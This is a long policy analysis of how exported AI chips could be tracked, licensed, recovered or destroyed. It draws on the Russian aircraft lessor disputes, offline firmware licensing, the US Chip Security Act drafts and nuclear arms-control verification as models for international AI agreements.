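This procedure assumes that the local government will tolerate it. In February 2022 Russia had at least 400 airliners on lease from Western owners, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian Aviation*. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU sanctions gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases.

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the judgment in the later London insurance trial, describes how the lessors tried to get their aircraft back. Two days after the invasion, AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly their leased planes to France, Spain or Ireland. It then sent notices of default and ended the leases, much as in the graded response above. Recovery depended mostly on where each plane was. AerCap recovered one in Turkey and another under maintenance in Taiwan, but failed to stop two from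 leaving the Dominican Republic. One of these flew from Russia to Egypt a few days later, and AerCap eventually recovered it. AirInsight reported that lessors repossessed only about 80 aircraft in all.

Russia blocked the return of the others in stages:

- **5 March.** The aviation regulator recommended that airlines stop flying leased aircraft abroad, because foreign authorities might detain them.
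- **10 March.** A government resolution banning the export of aircraft and engines took effect.
- **14 March.** A new law let the regulator certify foreign-leased aircraft as airworthy. Rules issued that month let airlines register them in Russia without the owner's consent.
- **12 May.** The export ban had exempted aircraft on international journeys. An amendment removed the exemption for aircraft going back to lessors from "unfriendly" countries.

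Transport Minister Vitaly Savelyev said that Russia had moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register by 22 March. In June he denied that it had seized any, and pointed out that airlines were still paying rent in roubles into accounts at the central bank.

His denial shows why officials should consider who is using the equipment as well as government orders. The airlines were under pressure from their government, but they kept flying the planes. If a foreign government takes over a data centre and the company keeps using the chips there, the company shouldn't get its deposit back.

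The deposits that lessors held covered little of their losses. FlightGlobal reported BOC Aviation's figures for 17 aircraft and, in a separate article, AerCap's figures. Maintenance reserves are payments lessors collect in advance for future overhauls. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the airline doesn't.

| Lessor | Aircraft value written off or reduced | Security | Share covered |
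|---|---|---|---|
| BOC Aviation | $791 million | $22.5 million in deposits | 3% |
| BOC Aviation | $791 million | $223 million in deposits and maintenance reserves | 28% |
| AerCap | $3.16 billion | $257 million from letters of credit | 8% |

These deposits were probably meant to cover missed rent and repairs rather than the loss of the aircraft. But they paid out quickly. AerCap received most of the money from its letters of credit soon after claiming it in early 2022. Some banks disputed their share, but paid almost all of it by the end of the year.

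### Who paid for the aircraft

Insurance took much longer. The lessors had policies that could pay if the airlines' own insurance didn't. These policies distinguished ordinary "all risks" from "war risks", which included seizure or detention by a government. The distinction mattered to AerCap because it had claimed $3.5 billion, but its war-risk cover was limited to $1.2 billion.

The trial ran from October 2024 to February 2025. In June the judge ruled that the war-risk insurers had to pay. According to Stewarts, he decided that the lessors had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect. The Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025) reports that the judgment covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines with an insured value of $4.7 billion, and that AerCap was entitled to about $1 billion. The Commercial Court then refused the war-risk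 insurers' application to appeal, according to Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute*.

Lessors also negotiated settlements over the airlines' own insurance. Insurance Journal's *Aviation Lessors Secure Settlements With Russia Totaling $2.5B for Trapped Planes* reports more than $2.5 billion in settlements for over a quarter of the roughly 400 stranded aircraft, or about $25 million per plane. In return, the lessors gave up ownership. One of AerCap's settlements needed approval from the US Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Aviation News Online, because sanctions restrict such deals.

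Some lessors eventually recovered most or all of their losses. SMBC Aviation Capital, which had 34 jets stuck in Russia, had received $1.4 billion by May 2025 against a loss of $1.6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Aircraft Lessor SMBC’s Proceeds From Russian Jet Insurance Settlements Hit $1.4B* (2025). AerCap had collected $3.0 billion by February 2026, more than its initial loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026). AerCap was still receiving money later that year, including $28 million from a Russian airline and its insurer for two aircraft, according to The Currency (2026).

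The owners got their money and Russia kept the planes, which is a good result for a leasing company but would be a failure for an export control. A deposit can also compensate an owner, but it can't recover equipment from a state that wants to keep it. A larger deposit probably wouldn't have helped, since Savelyev said that giving up the aircraft would leave Russia without aviation. A government that considers AI chips essential might make the same choice.

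Chips would also be easier than aircraft to use after a seizure. An aircraft needs certified parts and up-to-date maintenance records. Fortune (2022) noted that without those records, a lessor might have to spend millions of dollars on checks and could find it cheaper to write the plane off. A seized H100 needs power, cooling and occasional repairs, and its history hardly affects what it can do. Even for aircraft, the Russian government expected in a June 2022 plan that at least 70% of the foreign fleet would remain operational until the end of 2025.

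### Can an expiring licence stop a missing chip?

Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its holder kept getting permission to use it. Unlike a deposit, this could make a chip less useful to a smuggler or a government that has taken it. A location check can't stop a chip from running either.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. A licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a fixed amount of use. It works like this:

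1. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the holder loads it onto the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection.
2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and whether it has used that licence before.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records it as used and starts work.
4. The chip counts its clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its calculations, and subtracts them from the allowance.
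5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

If an inspection found that 16 chips were missing, the regulator could cut them off by issuing no more licences for them, without having to find the chips or send them a command. The chips would keep running until they had used up their existing licences. Petrie therefore suggests requiring proof from each chip that it has used its old licences before it gets more, so that holders can't build up a large stock.

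The chip needs three security features. It must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and it must block downgrades to older firmware that lacks the licence check. It also needs permanent memory that the holder can't rewrite, to store its identity and record used licences. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though it doesn't show how much of that memory is free.

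The memory needed to record used licences could be a serious limit. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds left. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones. But a chip in this design loses the rest of its allowance whenever it loses power, so restarting it to clear an error can also use up a licence. The chip could instead request permission from the regulator at every start, which would avoid the memory limit but make the data centre depend on a quick reply.

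Petrie thought that existing chips could get a firmware version within a year and that a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. No chip maker appears to have adopted the design. The scheme would work best on chips that leave the factory with it, because a smuggler who already has an H100 has no reason to install an update that could stop the chip from working.

The firmware version would be vulnerable to physical tampering, although Petrie expects that attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A government that had seized a large stock could afford to try. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. They also suggest that if governments could reliably locate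 chips and disable those in forbidden countries, they might have less reason to restrict sales to the countries that smugglers pass through.

### Mistakes and misuse

Wrongly refusing a licence could stop a company's work, which is more serious than the interest it loses when a refund is wrongly blocked. If the regulator wrongly refused licences for one chip in 1,000 each month, a training job on 1,000 chips would have a 63% chance of losing at least one chip in any month, and a single stopped chip can interrupt the whole job. If the regulator's systems failed for longer than the licences lasted, every chip could stop.

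The regulator could reduce these risks by giving holders enough licences to last through a short outage, and by continuing to license a disputed chip until its holder has had time to explain. Both precautions would also give a smuggler more time to use the chip. In the example, it would make sense to refuse new licences from day 45 for the 32 chips still missing, while keeping an emergency procedure for any that turned up.

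Misuse is harder to prevent because the regulator needs no new technology to refuse licences for other reasons. Petrie mentions that the regulator could slow down licences for everyone if a very dangerous AI capability appeared. It could use the same power to pressure an ally in a trade dispute. It might also ask licence applicants who is using the chips and for what, which would give it commercially sensitive information.

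Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions, because they might avoid refusing a licence when that would bring bad publicity. He also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, mainly so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a licence. If some regulators were in the buyers' countries, this could also reassure foreign customers. But if every signature were necessary, any one country could shut down honest data centres by refusing to sign. Requiring two signatures out of three would avoid that, although two governments could still act together against the third.

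Legal limits on disabling chips would also help. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, but the clause that the bill's supporters quote prohibits less. A law on offline licensing would need to list the permitted reasons for refusing a licence and let the holder appeal before the chip stops working.

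## What do US rules and bills require?

US law doesn't yet require exporters to track the AI chips they have sold abroad, but Congress may soon change this. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet released the final package or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, though the White House could still ask for changes.

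The same package includes two related bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Only the Chip Security Act deals mainly with what happens to a chip after export.

The defence bill that the House passed had no comparable chip measures (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The three bills came in through the Senate and gained support in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the growing support to a New York Times report that US intelligence considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang to be a Chinese asset. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned 11 days later.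 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded and that the Trump administration had not endorsed the bills.

Trump may sign them anyway because he wants the defence spending. An advocate of AI regulation quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. He gave that figure before news of Scott's approval.

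### Duties already in force

The strictest tracking duties now apply to data centres that volunteer for them by becoming Data Center Validated End Users. These data centres must keep inventory logs, report twice a year and accept visits by US officials. In return, suppliers can ship them controlled chips without a separate licence for each order.

These logs are the closest thing to a chip registry under current rules, but a shell company has no reason to apply for a status that subjects it to inspections. Operators also report only every six months, so a dishonest one would have time to move chips before BIS could detect it from the reports.

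The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Kasanmascheff adds that an operator can also need a licence when it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has. The chips do not move in that case, so checking locations or counting racks would not reveal a violation, and an inspector would need the operator's customer records.

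BIS set separate conditions for sales to China in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm their performance. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and its shipments of a product to China can't exceed half its shipments of that product to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips may not go to military users.

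Most of these conditions apply before the chip leaves the United States, and none appears to require the buyer to return it or prove its destruction. Checking its location by network timing would add little, because the chip is supposed to be in China. BIS would need to know whether the approved buyer still had it, and timing can't distinguish that buyer's site from a military laboratory in the same city.

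Sales have fallen far short of what the licences allow. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. That would pay for about 64,000 chips at the 2024 server price. Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's quarterly revenue against approvals for two companies. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

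### Does the Chip Security Act require tracking?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act 42–0 in March 2026, but press accounts of that version conflict. Asianet Newsable reported that it mandates location verification, while ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that it doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

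The bill has changed a great deal. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. A July 2025 draft, filed with the House Rules Committee, would have allowed site audits and company certifications as alternatives. Another draft that August, for the previous year's defence bill, would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" and allowed a year to introduce it (House Rules Committee (2025)).

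Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the act in the House, offered a much longer text in June 2026. This version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. Any of these would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
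- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
- another method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip was not diverted.

The June text therefore requires verification but not tracking technology. ZDNet Korea's account is probably right for the March version too, because the drafts before and after it both accepted audits. Eastland described the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with this, and her sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes.

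Commerce could still make tracking compulsory for some buyers. The June text lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could apparently demand timed replies from data centres in Malaysia but accept audits from those in Norway. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
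|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | The main export categories for AI chips and computers | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Main requirement | Location verification | Reliable verification by audit, company statement, timed reply or another method |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of problems | Licence holders must promptly report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check can't clear a chip |
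| Record of chips | Commerce may keep one, using information from licence holders | Commerce may keep one, using information from designers, sellers, distributors and others |
| Waiver | None | Allowed under several conditions |
| Deposit, return or proof of destruction | None | None |

### What the June text would miss

The act would cover only data-centre products, not gaming cards, even though Chinese workshops have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 for use in servers. It also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought a server from an American company might get one with no security mechanism.

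The June text also covers a narrower kind of diversion than the Senate bill. Its test is whether a chip has reached a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. Moving a rack from Singapore to the Malaysian state of Johor wouldn't count unless Commerce had named Malaysia. Network checks suit this test because they can rule out China more easily than they can rule out a short move. But a company that illegally transferred its chips to a forbidden buyer in the same city could still pass.

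Much would depend on how Commerce defined an acceptable audit. The text doesn't specify who must carry out the audit, how often, or whether anyone has to switch on a server. It also accepts "inventories", which holders might be able to compile themselves. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled a company audit of this general kind. Commerce could refuse such audits because the act requires *reliable* verification, but a lenient rule might accept them.

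Company statements come with a stronger condition, because a US company must certify that it or its subsidiaries keep secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. It would have to supervise repairs, so it couldn't rely on its own statement if it sent a faulty H100 to an independent workshop in Shenzhen. The text is unclear about what a foreign organisation that Commerce considers reliable would have to certify. This matters because large foreign cloud companies would probably ask for this status.

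Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the available methods and their costs, and 270 days to propose a rule. If Trump signed the June text on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposal on 27 September and the final rule by the end of that year. The rule would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so an H100 that is already abroad and stays with the same owner might never need a check.

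The waiver is harder to use than ZDNet Korea's summary suggests. Commerce would have to find that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests. It would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that escape these requirements. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would make it difficult, though not impossible, to quietly exempt one manufacturer.

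### Rewards for informants and a withdrawn rule

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473) would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, protect their identity and prohibit retaliation against them. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 with a substitute text, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor (2026). It still needs the House's approval, and it isn't among the three chip bills that Eastland reported as cleared for the defence package.

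A $10 million fine would earn an informant between $1 million and $3 million, enough to tempt a warehouse worker who had seen somebody moving serial-number stickers. But the informant would get nothing if the culprit was a shell company with no assets to pay the fine. By contrast, the authorities would already hold a forfeited deposit. If the law treated that deposit as a fine when calculating rewards, an informant who exposed the loss of 1,000 chips could receive at least about $4.4 million, based on the deposit of $43,750 per chip calculated earlier.

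A draft Commerce Department rule would have tied foreign buyers' permission for very large chip orders to investment in the United States, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026. Like the Emirati investment terms, the investment condition would have been a poor substitute for a deposit.

### The dispute over cost and lost sales

Opponents argue that tighter rules will drive customers to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the three bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls.

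He fears that the same will happen with chips, and that lower foreign sales will leave American companies with less money for research. He cites competition from Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The industry also complains that the technology is untested, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could create new security weaknesses.

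The sponsors reply that the act protects American industry. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says it extends good security practices that companies already follow and draws on industry feedback. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that making chips harder to steal protects American jobs. The Senate bill also stated that verified chips could justify looser export rules and larger shipments to allies, in which case the checks could increase sales.

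The satellite comparison fits the AI OVERWATCH Act better than the Chip Security Act. The 1998 law made foreign customers depend on American permission for any satellite with American parts. The June text of the Chip Security Act lets a company comply through audits, which many large cloud providers could probably arrange without changing their chips. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence here because it took place in China, where US restrictions and Beijing's policy limit Nvidia's sales. Counting servers in Malaysia would have little effect on the Chinese market.

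The direct cost also looks small. The highest estimate for a network of landmarks is $12.5 million a year, and private inspections might cost another $2.5 million for every million chips. A million chips at the 2024 price would sell for $37.5 billion. If the checks led customers to cancel 1% of those orders, sellers would lose $375 million in revenue, 25 times the combined cost of the landmarks and inspections. The opponents' case therefore depends on how many customers would leave, and neither they nor the sponsors offer an estimate.

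Fewer customers would leave if accepting the checks got them a licence sooner, but the June text doesn't provide for this. Under that text, Commerce would only recommend where export rules could become more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, so the sponsors' answer on lost sales depends on a later BIS decision.

### Could Commerce require a deposit anyway?

Neither the Senate bill nor the June text requires a deposit, the return of a chip or proof of its destruction. The June text mentions the end of a chip's life only once, where it requires a company making its own statements to control disposal. The same condition in the July 2025 draft covered control and operation but not disposal. A company could meet the new condition by certifying that it manages disposal securely, without proving that any chip was destroyed. Existing law goes further in one narrow case, the export exception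 for replacement parts.

Commerce could introduce some of the missing measures without another law. Both texts let it verify a chip's ownership and location in any manner it considers appropriate, which seems broad enough for random return requests. Both also permit a record of chips that would list location and end user, but Commerce would have to add each chip's serial number and whether it was still in service for the record to be useful for decommissioning.

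A deposit has less support in either text because it isn't evidence of a chip's location, so it wouldn't count as a chip security mechanism. BIS can attach conditions to individual licences and might try to require a deposit that way. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application, and a buyer could argue that a compulsory deposit is such a fee. That argument would be weaker if the money sat in a private escrow account, earned interest and normally went back to the buyer, but stronger if the Treasury kept a forfeited deposit. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by explicitly authorising deposits.

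## Could rival states use these checks under an agreement?

Export rules let BIS pressure companies to accept inspections, because a company that refuses one may not get its next shipment. Rival states have no such authority over each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI development, each would have to let the other's inspectors in and could later expel them.

No such agreement exists, but researchers have studied how states could verify compliance with one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers several possible rules, including a cap on the computing power used to train a single AI model. The paper proposes locating each side's chips first, because a state can't account for the use of chips it doesn't know about.

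### When a government may be cheating

A government can tell its customs officers, police and courts what to write, whereas a smuggler has to deceive them. A police report helps to show that thieves robbed a data centre in Malaysia, but it is very weak evidence when the suspect is the government that employs the police. Customs stamps, court filings and certificates from local destruction firms have the same weakness, so the rival state's inspectors would have to see the chips for themselves.

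A government also has more resources than a smuggler for extracting a chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem for location checks over a network, and think chips would probably need better protection before such checks could be used. Physical inspections could start immediately. Baker and colleagues also doubt that today's chips could resist a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in certain security features of its own and AMD's products. The count doesn't cover Nvidia's accelerators, which need similar protections.

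The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that their treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. The host country could accompany the inspectors, control their travel and check their equipment, as long as it didn't interfere with the inspection.

These arrangements lasted only while both sides wanted them. The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START, their last nuclear treaty, during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty after invading Ukraine. A state's refusal to cooperate can still serve as a warning. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, can report a state that won't let it resolve its doubts, without having to prove that the state diverted nuclear material. In practice, it seems to do this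 mainly when it already has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

### Equipment that both sides trust

An inspector who wants to test a chip has to connect a device to it. The host will suspect that the device copies its AI models, while the inspector will worry that the host has tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design and watch the devices being made. The host could scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart and limit what data can leave the rest. The inspecting side could put the devices in enclosures that show tampering.

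Confirming how a state trained a model would need much more equipment than counting its chips. Inspectors might have to repeat part of the training on a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the host would control what information left the building. To be counted, a chip only has to sign a number, so the host could clear the chip's memory beforehand and keep the test computer afterwards. The inspectors would leave with a list of serial numbers and results.

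This simplicity matters because cameras, seals and inspectors are available now, while more ambitious tools are years away. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as secure counters of a chip's calculations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

Inspections would still reveal where a country keeps its chips and how many it has. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar disclosures when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Retired chips should be the least sensitive part of the stock, because they no longer run anything. But a manufacturer might object to a rival state's inspectors opening its latest chips to examine the circuits.

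### From the factory to the shredder

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. This chain of custody would show that nobody had assembled large numbers of chips in an undeclared data centre. Holders of small quantities might be exempt. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and might also use cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake.

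That proposal takes up one paragraph. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* contains a more detailed plan from two years earlier. Chips suitable for data centres could be only at declared factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. The plan then goes through the ways a state could get chips out of this system:

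| Way to obtain undeclared chips | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| A declared factory underreports its output | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitors at the exits |
| The state builds a secret factory | Satellite images, equipment suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| A data centre or storage site passes chips on | Checks on randomly chosen chips, cameras |
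| Chips disappear in transit | Cameras during the journey, checks at the destination |
| An elimination facility keeps chips | Inspectors and cameras, or a long storage period before destruction |

A dishonest site operator could claim that any chip an inspector asked to see had left the day before. The plan therefore suggests a minimum time between receiving chips and shipping them out, which would give inspectors a chance to see them. The IAEA has a similar rule for some nuclear material.

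Monitors at factory exits would probably work less well for chips than they did for missiles. The monitors that the United States and the Soviet Union stationed outside a few missile factories only had to examine objects large enough to contain a banned missile, while an accelerator fits in a bag. New START did not continue this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

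The storage period is meant to make chips obsolete before anyone can divert them from an elimination facility. Storage would remove the need to witness each destruction, but someone would have to guard the chips for years. Better algorithms may also let a state do more with old chips. The witnessed shredding described earlier for companies gives a more definite result.

Baker presents this plan as evidence that methods states have accepted for nuclear weapons could also account for chips, but he doesn't recommend adopting it. He tentatively considers the combination of checks highly reliable. He bases that judgement on how many of them overlap, since nobody has tested the system.

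### How two rivals destroyed their missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a useful comparison for an elimination facility. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and a protocol set out how. The chip column in the table below adapts the destruction procedure described earlier for use between two states.

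| Step | INF missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The owner gives at least 30 days' notice | The owner also lists the serial numbers |
| 2. Removal of parts | The owner may remove the nuclear device and guidance system | The processor and memory must stay in place |
| 3. Identification | An inspector confirms the type and number, and may look inside the canisters | An inspector asks each working chip to sign a challenge |
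| 4. Custody | An inspector continuously watches any missile stage due for burning | Inspectors use seals and cameras until destruction |
| 5. Destruction | The owner blows up, burns, crushes or cuts up the missile | The owner shreds the processor and memory |
| 6. Record | Both sides confirm the result in writing | Both sides sign before the chip registry closes the entry |

The second step is the most important difference. The INF Treaty banned missiles but not warheads, so each side could keep its nuclear devices. A chip agreement would achieve almost nothing if it let owners remove the valuable parts first.

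The protocol also required an owner who lost a missile in an accident to report it within 48 hours, and it let the other side inspect the site. Handling chip failures this way would be impractical, because a fleet of a million chips would have about 12 failures a day at the replacement rate of the supercomputer Delta. The owner would instead have to keep the dead chips in sealed storage until inspectors came to watch their destruction.

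The two countries eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, but detecting new ones was harder. Russia later developed a banned missile, and according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the United States did not accuse it of doing so until about five years after development began. The delay may not have mattered much militarily, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

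The INF Treaty was also simpler to check because it banned a whole class of missile. Once the destruction was over, any such missile was a violation unless the treaty made an exception for it. Most chips would remain legal under an AI agreement, so an inspector who found one would have to check whether its owner had declared it.

### Chips made before the registry

Each state would first declare the chips it already had, and would be tempted to leave some out. Random checks of the declared chips would not reveal the missing ones. The INF Treaty had a similar problem. The Soviet Union had transferred some SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered, to its Eastern European allies, and this became public only in 1990.

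Baker and colleagues call existing chips "a challenge" but think inspectors could perhaps verify many of them retroactively. The obvious method is to compare each country's declaration with manufacturers' sales there. This would work only if both sides opened their records. American records alone would miss much of China's stock, because Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

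Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine what happens as dangerous AI requires less computing power. An agreement would then have to cover smaller groups of chips. They conclude that tracking new chips would remain feasible while finding hidden ones would not. Their evidence varies a great deal in quality:

| Claim | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to a known company | Modelled from sales, prices and analysts' estimates |
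| Data centres that researchers have located contain 15% of those chips | Sites confirmed with documents and satellite images, chip total modelled |
| Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW | Measured in one small study, without deliberate concealment |
| About a million chips are unaccounted for | Judged |
| States can keep tracking new chips as the relevant amount falls | Judged from the small number of key suppliers |
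| A state could hide a cluster equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s | Judged |

Epoch AI produced the ownership figures by estimating total sales, dividing them among the large companies, and putting the rest in a category called "Other". It did not trace the 15.7 million chips individually. Its *AI Chip Owners* also warns that it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. These estimates could help inspectors notice a declaration that was far too low, but they couldn't prove that 10,000 chips were missing.

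Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. About 78% of the chips have an assigned owner, but only 15%, or about 3 million, are in located data centres. The search for these sites concentrated on large ones, so a more thorough search could find many more chips. The 4.5 million chips without a named owner include 1.12 million attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million. The remaining million would still be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

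### What satellites can find

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW of power. Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building makes it look unusual from above. In one test, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish 10 MW as a precise limit for detection, and intelligence agencies may do better.

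The test also depends on someone already having an image of the right building. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, but it relies on news, permits and other records to decide where to look. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says its search may miss many data centres below 100 MW, which could together contain a lot of computing power. In an open search, the practical limit may therefore be closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW.

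Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records help little at that size because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

People may be better sources of information about secret data centres than satellites are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examines four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth country, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A data centre also needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it, though a small one needs fewer of them.

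### Is tracking new chips really easier?

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading accelerators need, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could count chips at a few factories and follow them to declared data centres. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

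The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that every important factory accepts inspectors. As Huawei grows, a larger share of the chips relevant to an agreement would come from factories under Beijing's control. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't model how the United States and China would check each other. The hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China also show that tracking in practice falls far short of what is technically possible.

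Tracking would require more checks as smaller diversions began to matter. Under the sampling formula used for audits, inspectors would need about 4,650 random checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 of 20.2 million declared chips were missing, and about 46,500 if only 1,000 were missing.

They would also have to visit more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW. Visiting each twice a year would take 670 to 2,650 inspections, fewer than the roughly 2,900 the IAEA carries out annually. Lowering the limit to 0.1 MW would bring in 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and require 20,000 to 60,000 visits a year.

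Even so, an agreement could start with new chips, and the old ones would gradually matter less. If no new chips reached hidden sites, the hidden stock would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. Few of the hidden chips would fail, so this decline would depend on newer chips being faster. The danger would shrink only if the hidden share fell faster than better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed to break the agreement.

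### Could states post collateral?

A company could keep its deposit in an American bank, but China would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement for its own money. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China would expect to lose its deposit in any serious crisis. The United States would be just as reluctant to leave money in a Chinese bank.

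A neutral country could hold the money instead, as Algeria did during the Iran hostage crisis. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The money could leave the account only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Both sides could see whether the hostages had left, and their departure took less than a day.

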